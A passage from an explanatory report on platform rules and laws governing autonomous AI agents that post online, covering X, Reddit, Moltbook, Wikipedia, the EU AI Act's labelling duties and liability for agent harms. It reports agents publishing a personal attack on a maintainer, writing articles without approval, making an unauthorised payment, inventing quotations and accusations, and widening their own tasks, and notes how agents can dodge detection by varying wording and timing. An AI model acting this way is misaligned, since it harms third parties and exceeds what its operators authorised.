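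A later statement from Bier also conflicts with the approval process. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes him as writing that using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission". The *Automation rules* praise AI reply bots for timely help and "innovative interactions", but require X to approve them first. The rules are the better guide to what X permits, though Bier's posts probably give a clearer idea of what its staff are trying to remove. An operator who wants an agent to reply to people should get X's approval in writing and keep a copy in case they need to appeal.

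### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit introduced labels and human verification in 2026, but neither applies to everyone. PPC Land (2026) reports that chief executive Steve Huffman announced the measures on 25 March in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), accounts that use automation carry an "[App]" label, which began appearing on profiles on 31 March. Developers can register apps built on Reddit's developer platform and other automated accounts that follow its rules.

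Reddit checks whether a human is behind an account only when the account looks suspicious. One signal is how quickly the account writes or posts, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Reddit intends the check to confirm that someone is human without revealing who they are. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* indicates that the company was still considering how to do this.

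Reddit's policies don't prohibit using AI to write posts or comments, so a person can paste in a chatbot's answer without a label, but a simple script that posts football scores needs one. This distinction makes sense if the label is meant to show whether software runs the account rather than who wrote the words.

### Moltbook under Meta

Moltbook has no reason to keep agents out, so its rules mainly cover who is responsible for them. Meta bought the site in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Moltbook changed its terms a few days later. According to Digital Today, citing Business Insider, the new terms include the statement "AI agents are not granted legal rights" and make users fully responsible for what their agents do. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* adds that this responsibility covers omissions. That would presumably include an agent's failure to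 take down a false claim.

This rule is clearer than a general one that users should behave well, and operators can't excuse themselves by saying the agent acted alone. It is less fair if agents still follow an instruction file from Moltbook's server, as they did in January 2026, because an operator could then be responsible for an action that the file prompted. The terms also warn users not to rely on AI-generated content for facts or decisions, so an agent that repeats claims from Moltbook on another site is using material that Moltbook doesn't vouch for.

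### Wikipedia's approval process

Wikipedia asks for far more in advance than the other hosts. Under the May 2024 version of its bot policy, an operator opens a separate account for the bot, with a name that makes the automation obvious, usually by ending in "Bot". The operator then files a public request, which must state precisely what the bot will do, whether it runs automatically, how often and at what rate. Applicants should be editors in good standing with experience in the kind of task they propose.

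A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, typically allows a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, and other editors can comment. If the bot does well, the group approves that task and the account receives a "bot" flag. The flag hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so fewer people will look at each one, which helps explain why the group wants to see the bot work first. A completely new task usually requires another request.

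The policy also restricts what an approved bot can do. An unsupervised bot should not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, because it can't reliably recognise every case in which an odd spelling is right. Exceptions are possible if the operator shows that no such errors will occur, or if the community accepts some errors, as it does for bots that undo vandalism. Deciding what belongs in an article takes more judgement than correcting spelling, so TomWikiAssist, the agent that wrote articles without approval, would probably have had little chance of getting it even if its operator had applied.

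In March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia also adopted a guideline against using language models to generate or rewrite article text. It has narrow exceptions for basic copyediting of an editor's own writing and for translation, but both require a human to check the result, so neither covers an agent that works alone. The guideline covers different conduct from the bot policy. For example, a person who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article breaks the guideline without running a bot.

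### Why rules for scripts fit agents badly

Older bots were mostly a nuisance because they did the same thing too often. X therefore restricts duplicate posts, bulk following and excessive use of its API, and Reddit considers how fast an account writes. On Wikipedia, the accepted norm in 2024 was that a bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. The hobbyist's agent is allowed 18 public actions a day and averages one every 80 minutes, with different wording each time, so checks for speed, volume and repetition would probably miss it.

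A model can also express one message in hundreds of ways. X prohibits "substantially similar" posts as well as identical ones, which formally covers these variations, but software can detect copied text much more easily than a repeated argument. Regular posting hours may still reveal an agent, as the 59-hour record did for MJ Rathbun, but detecting the pattern takes days of data, and an operator can vary the schedule.

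Approval is also a problem because it relies on the program continuing to behave as it did in the trial. An ordinary script behaves much the same until somebody edits it, but an agent may behave differently after the provider updates the model, after a line in its persona file changes, or because of what it read the day before. A host that approves an agent could record the model and the persona file's fingerprint, and require a new trial when either changes. This would not cover the agent's memory, which changes at every run.

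Some existing rules suit agents well. X requires consent before an automated reply, which protects a researcher from one unwanted comment as well as from a thousand, and a link to a responsible human is useful however fast the agent posts. But these rules depend on the operator declaring the agent. To find undeclared agents, hosts have to infer automation from behaviour, and this is where they mistake people for agents.

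### Enforcement and wrongly flagged humans

Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after users began to notice familiar accounts disappearing, Bier said X was removing up to 208 bots a minute. He also announced the removal of 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. He said most of them posted about artificial intelligence to build an audience and attract paid promotion from AI companies.

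These figures come from X and measure how many accounts it suspended, not how many were bots. At 208 suspensions a minute, X would suspend about 300,000 accounts in a day. If 1% of those suspensions were mistakes, about 3,000 of the accounts would belong to legitimate users. The 1% is only an illustration, because X's announcements include no error rate.

Complaints show that X sometimes flags accounts by mistake. One user told Bier that X had flagged their account as spam and reinstated it about 12 hours after they requested a review. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in May that long-standing users were seeing a message that their activity looked automated, and one thread suggested that very active accounts were the most affected. X's software would produce this pattern if it relied on posting volume, since an enthusiastic person can easily post more than 18 times a day.

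Appeals don't always work as quickly. In another report, PiunikaWeb describes vague suspension notices, instant rejections of appeals, and emails saying an account had been restored when the user still couldn't get in. One person claimed to have been locked out of an account with 249,000 followers for more than four months. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, and some of these users may have broken a rule, but the complaints are good evidence that a person can't count on a quick correction.

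Open disclosure may not protect an agent from suspension. In *I'm an autonomous AI agent that got suspended on Twitter*, Joey recounts losing an X account without warning on its eleventh day, although the bio identified it as a bot. Nobody has verified the story, and X requires more than a notice in the bio, so the suspension may have been correct. But operators have less reason to comply if platforms treat compliant agents the same as hidden ones.

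Bier described a spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. He said that X now responds within 12 to 18 hours, where the old Twitter would have taken months. The hobbyist's agent could run three times in 12 hours, and a spammer can do far more.

### Where Marsh's agent could operate

Marsh could run the agent on X after several changes. It would need the "Automated" label, a bio naming Marsh as the operator, and a link to an account Marsh uses personally. The agent would have to stop replying to people until X gave written approval, and after that it could answer only people who mentioned or quoted it, unless Marsh paid for an Enterprise plan. It also shouldn't tag a paper's authors in its posts, since they haven't asked to hear from it.

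Marsh's current opt-out, an email that Marsh reads in the evening, is too slow for X. The posting gateway should recognise "stop" and similar phrases in replies and block further contact immediately. X also forbids developers from inferring or storing information about users' health. An agent that covers sleep research could easily break this rule by noting in its memory that a commenter has insomnia, so its memory shouldn't contain notes about individual X users. With these changes the agent would comply with the written rules, though X might still suspend it by mistake, and perhaps Marsh's own account too.

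Reddit would probably accept the agent if Marsh registered it for the "[App]" label and kept it to communities whose moderators allow automated comments. Marsh should ask the moderators before the first post. If Reddit asked the account to prove that it was human, Marsh should tell Reddit that the account is automated. Marsh could perhaps pass the check in person, but this would mislead Reddit about who writes the comments.

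The agent couldn't write or expand Wikipedia articles. Marsh could apply to run a bot with a much narrower task, such as listing citations to retracted sleep studies so that a human editor could decide what to do about each. The May 2024 policy also lets operators run a bot without approval if it affects only their own user pages or the bot's, and isn't disruptive. Marsh could test the list there, but under either arrangement the bot would do little of what Marsh set up the agent to do.

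Moltbook would require the fewest changes. Marsh would have to be at least 13 and accept responsibility for everything the agent did there. Marsh should also either keep any instruction file from the site out of the agent's standing tasks, or save a copy, read it and have the agent use only that copy.

Marsh should keep the agent off Bluesky, Mastodon and GitHub until a check of their current rules shows that it can comply. Mastodon consists of separately run servers, so permission on one wouldn't necessarily apply on another. Individual GitHub projects may have stricter rules than the site. Matplotlib, for example, required a human who understood the code to take part in each submission, a condition that an agent working alone can't meet.

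## Which laws apply

A host can suspend Marsh's agent for breaking its terms, but Marsh can be fined, or made to pay damages to Dr Lind, the hypothetical researcher the agent misquoted, only under the law. Legislators wrote hardly any of the relevant laws with such agents in mind. In the EU, many operators must now by law disclose that a machine wrote a post. Very few operators anywhere are legally required to keep logs or fit a stop control, but almost any operator could face a claim from someone their agent has harmed.

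### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain "authority" as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, which doesn't require technical control. So an operator who starts an agent is using it under their own authority even if they never read its posts.

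A company can have both roles, for example by building a system and publishing with it. Employees who run the system on the company's instructions aren't separate deployers, and the company is still the deployer if it uses contractors. A host that only carries other people's posts isn't a deployer, and neither is a firm that hires an advertising agency but has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI.

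These roles are hard to apply to an OpenClaw agent. Anthropic provides the model, OpenClaw's developers provide the framework, and Marsh adds a persona file, tools and a schedule. In one of the Commission's examples, a company becomes the provider of a new system when it modifies an existing generative system, perhaps with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. Writing a persona file is a much smaller change than retraining a model, but the agent that reads sleep papers and posts about them didn't exist until Marsh connected the parts. A company in Marsh's position should plan on being both provider and deployer. OpenClaw's open-source licence doesn't remove the transparency duties in Article 50, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover that article.

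The Act also applies to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the output, but not if the output gets there through channels they could neither foresee nor control. The Commission gives posting deepfakes on the open internet as an example of foreseeable distribution. By the same reasoning, a Californian company that posts on a public research site should expect readers in the EU.

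### What personal use means for a hobbyist

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, gives the example of a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The activity becomes professional if it regularly brings the person an economic benefit, or if it is part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work.

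Marsh earns nothing from the agent, so by this account Marsh isn't a deployer. A monthly payment from a mattress company would make Marsh one, but a single small donation probably wouldn't, because it isn't regular. If Marsh treated insomnia for a living and the agent brought in patients, the activity would be professional even if nobody paid for the posts.

A hobbyist shouldn't rely too heavily on this exclusion. A Conventus Law article on the May 2026 draft of the Guidelines described it as "narrower than it reads" and noted that the draft limited it where a personal activity affects the public. The Commission's page of answers contains no such limit, but the page isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *Lindqvist* (2003), that court read a similar exclusion in data protection law narrowly, holding that publishing personal data on a web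 page open to everyone was not a purely private activity.

The exclusion also has a gap, because Article 2(10) of the Act refers to the obligations of deployers and does not mention providers. If Marsh became a provider by assembling the agent, the wording doesn't clearly remove a provider's duties. A regulator seems unlikely to pursue a hobbyist over this, but labelling the posts avoids the question and takes almost no effort.

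### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission, the duty applies when a system is designed for a genuine two-way exchange, communicates without a human intermediary, and deals with natural persons. The law firm Gleiss Lutz adds that the exchange must happen in real time or nearly so. The duty applies even if a human could step in, and an answer falls outside it only if a human reviewed that particular answer and sent it.

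Marsh's agent mostly posts summaries, which aren't a two-way exchange. Its replies come closer, but it wakes every four hours, and an answer that arrives four hours later is hardly "near real time". An agent that wakes whenever someone mentions it would be covered much more clearly. But a delayed reply can mislead a reader just as easily, so it would be odd if a slower schedule freed an operator from the duty to disclose. A cautious operator would therefore disclose in both cases.

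The exception for obvious AI applies only if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would notice that they are dealing with an AI, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret it narrowly. An operator could probably rely on it on Moltbook, a site for agents, but the argument would be weak on a site where researchers and agents discuss papers in the same threads.

Gleiss Lutz also reports that, under the Guidelines, an agent dealing with people must disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Providers should build in this disclosure unless they can reliably rule out that their agent will interact with a person. This would have addressed one of the main problems in the matplotlib case, where the agent's website identified the software but not the operator. But this requirement is less legally secure than the basic duty, because Article 50(1) only requires that people know they are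 dealing with an AI. A court could decide that the Guidelines require more than the Act does.

### Marking and labelling text

Article 50 contains separate duties for machine-readable marks and visible labels. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a generative system to mark its output so that software can detect that it is artificial. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, but not source code, very short strings, or output that only machines will process. Systems that only assist with standard editing are also exempt. If the rule had applied in February 2026, it would have covered MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh but not the code that Shambaugh rejected.

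Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text, if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission lists public health among such matters, along with scientific developments that may be relevant to public debate. The requirement would normally cover summaries of sleep research, but it would not cover haiku about the moon.

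Readers must get this information clearly, and no later than when they first see the text. A notice on a profile page may come too late for someone who sees only one post. The line at the end of each of Marsh's posts, "AI agent, no human review", meets this requirement better. An invisible mark the provider has embedded can't replace a visible notice, because ordinary readers can't see it.

The exception for human review applies only if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and somebody holds legal responsibility for publishing it. Correcting the spelling doesn't meet the first condition. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as a failed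 fact-check.

Human review before publication therefore doesn't automatically remove the need for a label. If Marsh approved 18 drafts after checking only their tone, the exception wouldn't apply. Even careful reading might not be enough if Marsh knew little about sleep research. A company could use the exception if a sleep scientist compared each summary with the paper and had the power to reject it. The exception can't cover an agent that posts without approval, even if someone reads the posts the next day.

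### Dates, guidance and fines

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed some duties but left most of Article 50 on its original timetable. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August have four extra months to meet the marking duty.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, including visible labels for new text |
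| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and elections |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

An operator doesn't have to go back and label text that a model generated before 2 August 2026, though the Commission encourages it.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the cover note of 20 July, stated that the Guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, refers to them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages, every official EU language except Romanian. The page gives no separate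 date for formal adoption. The Guidelines' status affects how much weight a regulator might give them, but the duties come from the Act and already apply.

A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code covers machine-readable marks and the labelling of deepfakes and public-interest text. An organisation that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and may receive more requests for information from regulators.

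National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office handles some cases, such as when one company provides both the model and the system built on it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but regulators can take a smaller company's size into account.

### Logs and stop controls under the EU AI Act

The Act sets detailed rules on records and stopping only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use if they find a serious risk, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,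 training and authority.

Most publishing agents fall outside the high-risk rules because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, not by how independently they work. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Commenting on sleep research is not a listed use, even if the agent posts all day unsupervised.

The high-risk list covers some publishing agents. It includes systems intended to influence how people vote, so an agent that posts to win support for a candidate could be high-risk. An agent that places targeted job advertisements could be too. Operators of high-risk agents have until December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules, but that delay does not affect Article 50.

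An operator not covered by the high-risk rules may still need records. A company that leaves off a label because an expert reviewed the text will have to prove that the review took place. An audit log with the approver's name, the time and a fingerprint of the approved draft would be good evidence, but a ticked box with no explanation would not be.

### Disclosure laws in the United States

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, applies to accounts whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Section 17941 of the state's Business and Professions Code prohibits using such an account to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the user intends to deceive that person about the content in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Users who clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot are not liable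 under the section.

These conditions exclude most of the conduct described in this report. MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer over rejected code, which had nothing to do with a sale or an election. TomWikiAssist wrote encyclopedia articles. Marsh's agent discloses that it is an AI, and it would probably fall outside the law even if it didn't. The law could apply to a company that sells sleep trackers if its agent posed as a satisfied customer.

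AB 410, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed widening section 17941 so that bots would have to identify themselves more generally. An operator should check whether the section now includes that change before relying on a claim that every bot in California must identify itself.

Utah and Maine also have disclosure laws, mainly for businesses dealing with consumers. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from large AI providers, so it doesn't determine what a text-only agent must disclose. SB 53, another California law, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Those duties don't apply to a hobbyist who calls a model through an API.

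### China and Singapore

China's labelling rules are broader than California's. The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio and video. They require AI services to add visible labels in specified cases and to put identifying information in file metadata. Platforms must check for this information and label suspected AI content. Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, whether or not they intend to sell something or win a vote.

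A duty to label content doesn't identify the agent's operator, but China's national agent-identity system could. As He and colleagues describe it, the system splits the operator's identity between two government bodies. Services may require proof of identity for each request or accept requests without it. The design therefore allows for unregistered agents, and it doesn't by itself establish that the law requires every operator to join.

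Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary, but a court might consider published guidance when deciding what a careful operator would have done. The framework recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do before deploying it, make named people accountable, put technical controls in place, and give users the information they need. It covers records, stopping and human approval more directly than Article 50 does.

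### When the operator never read the text

In the United States, someone suing for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant published a false factual statement about them to others, that it damaged their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. An operator can't easily blame the agent, because software can't be a defendant. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, so the dispute would probably centre on what the operator did wrong.

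A public figure suing for defamation in the US must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This would be hard to prove against an operator who never saw the post, unless they had deliberately avoided finding out. A private person usually has to prove only that the defendant was negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care. Not having seen the post is a much weaker defence to negligence, because failing to check it may itself be negligent. Scientists don't become public figures merely by publishing research. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), in which a scientist sued a senator who had mocked his government grants.

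A careful operator also has to consider which harms are foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues argue that a defendant needs to foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk and does not excuse the operator. They add that published incidents affect what an operator ought to know. That argument is convincing for someone who set up a combative blogging agent after February 2026, by which time the attack on Shambaugh was well known. It is less convincing for the operator of a quiet agent that had summarised papers accurately for a year.

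The operator's position becomes much worse after a complaint. Before the complaint, Marsh can argue that nobody could have predicted the agent would accuse a researcher of faking data. If Marsh reads the complaint and leaves the accusation online for six days, Marsh can be faulted for knowing about the post and not removing it, as well as for any flaws in the agent's design.

Courts have decided few cases about false statements by AI, and none of the decisions below concerned an agent that publishes on a schedule. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, relying partly on the warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and found that the host had proved neither fault nor recoverable damages.

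Marsh could cite the warning in the agent's profile, but the radio host's case is only partly comparable. It concerned a private answer to one user who didn't believe it, whereas Marsh's agent publishes to everyone, and many readers will see the accusation without the warning.

A Canadian decision supports the opposite view. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument. The case involved a small tribunal, little money, and a claim for negligent misrepresentation, not defamation. Still, the tribunal clearly refused to treat software as a separate party that can take the blame.

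California has put a similar principle into statute. AB 316, approved in October 2025, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability or the share of the blame.

### Platform immunity

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites and their users from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It would probably protect the research site that hosted the agent's comment, even after Lind complained. A host can choose to delete a comment, but a target in the United States usually can't win damages from the host for carrying it, so she may need to find the operator.

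Marsh has a much weaker claim to this protection. The section treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a source of it, and Marsh chose the subject, wrote the persona file and told the agent to post. Setting up a machine to generate new posts is not much like forwarding a friend's email, though Marsh might argue that Anthropic's model composed the sentence and that Marsh merely passed it on. Courts haven't settled how the section applies to generative AI, so an operator would be unwise to rely on it.

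The model provider's position is also unsettled. Its model produced the words, so it seems to be at least a partial source, but the operator supplied the task and decided that nobody would check the result. A court could find that neither has immunity, and it would then still have to decide how much of the harm each caused.

### The analysis in *Acting with AI*

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a method for dividing responsibility among the user, the developer and others, using existing doctrines of American tort law, the law of civil wrongs. A court would look at the step that caused harm and use the agent's log to answer four questions. Did a human set a general objective? Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step? Was the step within the permissions the human had granted? Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example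 by affecting an outsider?

If an agent chose a harmful way to reach an authorised goal, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. American law often doesn't hold a client responsible for a contractor's methods if the client specified only the result. Yao applies this to a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the search but not the payment, so Yao would consider whether the developer or deployer should have required confirmation before a large commitment.

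When an agent replaces the user's goal with a new one, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for a private errand. Lawyers call this a "frolic", and the employer normally isn't responsible for it. Yao would then hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, so the claimant wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

Yao treats the attack on Shambaugh as a mixed case with three stages. The operator first authorised a lawful project of fixing code, responding on GitHub and blogging about the work. The agent then turned criticism of its code into a personal attack, which Yao places closer to the employee's frolic. Finally, the agent published the attack without human review, which raises the question of whether someone should have built in a confirmation step.

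Yao would judge operators by how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they disregarded signs of trouble. An operator who knowingly turns on an autonomous mode may bear more of the blame. But the main responsibility may still fall on a developer or deployer whose system could publish damaging claims without narrow permissions, a review step or checks that it was still pursuing the user's goal. Yao also doesn't accept that "send replies autonomously" permits an agent to invent accusations, unless the system gave detailed warnings or asked again first.

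Under the proposal, if the party that controls the logging keeps poor records, a court could also assume that the missing records were unfavourable to that party, or require it to disprove the claim. This would matter for OpenClaw, because the operator usually controls the server. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, would not be able to benefit simply by withholding the messages sent before the attack.

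Comparing an AI agent to a contractor may excuse operators too easily. A contractor is legally responsible for its own actions, so a victim who can't sue the client can sue the contractor. An AI agent has no money and can't appear in court. An operator also has far more control than an ordinary client, because they can rewrite the persona file, remove a tool or require approval for every post. If operators could reduce their liability by not using that control, the least attentive ones would get the most protection. The victim might then have no one to sue except the unpaid author of a free framework.

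Yao partly answers this by treating operators as more at fault if they knowingly gave the agent autonomy or ignored warnings. That works well for MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to stop asking how to respond, but less well for someone who accepts a framework's default settings without understanding them. It would be better to start with the operator's power to control the agent, whether or not they used it, and then consider whether a defect in someone else's product should shift some of the blame.

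The classification of the attack is also debatable. The operator told the agent to blog frequently and respond to comments, so a post about a rejected contribution is fairly directly related to the assigned task. A court might see the attack as a terrible way to do that task rather than a new goal. Under Yao's framework, that interpretation could replace strict liability for the developer with an inquiry into who controlled the method. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against judicial outcomes, and courts are free to ignore it.

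### Marsh as a hobbyist and as a company

Suppose Marsh lives in Dublin, earns nothing from the agent, and receives two complaints. Lind objects to the invented quotation about naps, and another researcher objects to a post that accused him of faking data. The table compares Marsh's legal position with that of a company that sells sleep trackers and runs the same agent, in Ireland or California.

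| Operator | Disclosure | Logs and stop control | Harm to a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist in Ireland | Probably no duty as a deployer; some risk of being a provider | No duty under the AI Act | Irish defamation law and other civil claims |
| Company in Ireland | Must label the research posts; may also have a provider's duties | No duty under the AI Act for this use | The same claims, against the company |
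| Hobbyist in California | No duty under the bot law for these posts | No general duty | Defamation and negligence; no defence that the AI acted autonomously |
| Company in California | Must not use a disguised bot to deceive people into buying; EU rules if it foresees EU readers | No general duty | The same claims, against the company |

In Ireland, the AI Act's personal-use exclusion would probably exempt Marsh from labelling under Article 50(4), but either researcher could still sue for defamation. Each EU country has its own defamation rules, and a claimant may not have to prove fault in the way an American claimant does. The researchers could also notify the host. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly, so a complaint has more legal force in Ireland than in California.

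From 2 August 2026, the Irish company would have to label its posts about sleep research, unless a qualified person had reviewed them and the company took editorial responsibility. This duty falls on the company as the deployer, even though an employee in marketing set up the agent. If the company also assembled the agent and put it into service under its own name, it should arrange for machine-readable marks and make sure the agent tells people in conversations that it is an AI. It should check what its model supplier already provides, since a mark that disappears when the agent pastes text into a post may not be enough.

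The EU's new Product Liability Directive will be of little use to either researcher because it doesn't compensate for a damaged reputation. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data. Blycha and colleagues note that a court deciding whether a product is defective can consider its ability to keep learning after release. That would be relevant if an agent's advice injured somebody, but not if the agent published a false quotation.

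If Marsh lived in Los Angeles, the bot law wouldn't apply to either post, since neither was meant to sell anything or influence a vote. The accusation of faking data would be the more serious of the two, because it alleges a fact about a researcher's honesty. The false quotation could also damage Lind's professional reputation. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court accepted that an altered quotation can be defamatory if the alteration materially changes its meaning. Lind would need to show that readers believed the sentence was hers and thought less of her for it.

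Both claims would probably depend on how careful Marsh was. The cap on posts, the contact address and the quick correction would help Marsh. It would help Lind that the agent had begun to read comments without Marsh's knowledge, since a more attentive operator would have noticed the new line in the task list. Marsh's disclosure statement could help either side. In it, Marsh was honest about the lack of review but also promised to pause the agent during a complaint about a named person. If Marsh broke that promise, the statement would show that Marsh knew what a careful operator should do.

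The Californian company would face similar claims and have more to lose. If the agent praised the company's tracker while posing as an independent enthusiast, the company would also risk breaking the bot law and the general rules against deceptive advertising. Its managers might not know the agent exists. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors can still be expected to know about harm from unapproved agents, because they must keep themselves informed about the business. This argument relies heavily on Australian and British authorities, so a Californian board could treat it as a warning but not as a statement of Californian law.

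Responsibility may extend to the companies that supply the software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let the plaintiff pursue a claim that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent in the legal sense. The court didn't find Workday liable. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and of making misleading statements about safety. OpenAI ran those agents itself, so the case may be more relevant to laboratories than to a supplier whose customer runs the agent.

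No general law requires Marsh to keep a log in either place, but deleting one after a complaint would be risky. An American court can penalise a party that destroys evidence once a lawsuit is likely. California normally allows one year to sue for defamation, usually counted from first publication. Marsh plans to keep the record of each post until a year after its removal, which would cover that period. Other inputs are kept for only 90 days, which could be a problem if they showed how the agent came to make a claim, so Marsh should save them as soon as anyone complains.

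A judgment doesn't guarantee payment. Yao notes that insurers have begun to sell AI liability policies to small businesses, which could help someone harmed by a company's agent, but a hobbyist may have neither insurance nor much money. A prompt correction would probably help Lind more than a lawsuit against Marsh, and to get the correction she needs a working contact address more than a new law.
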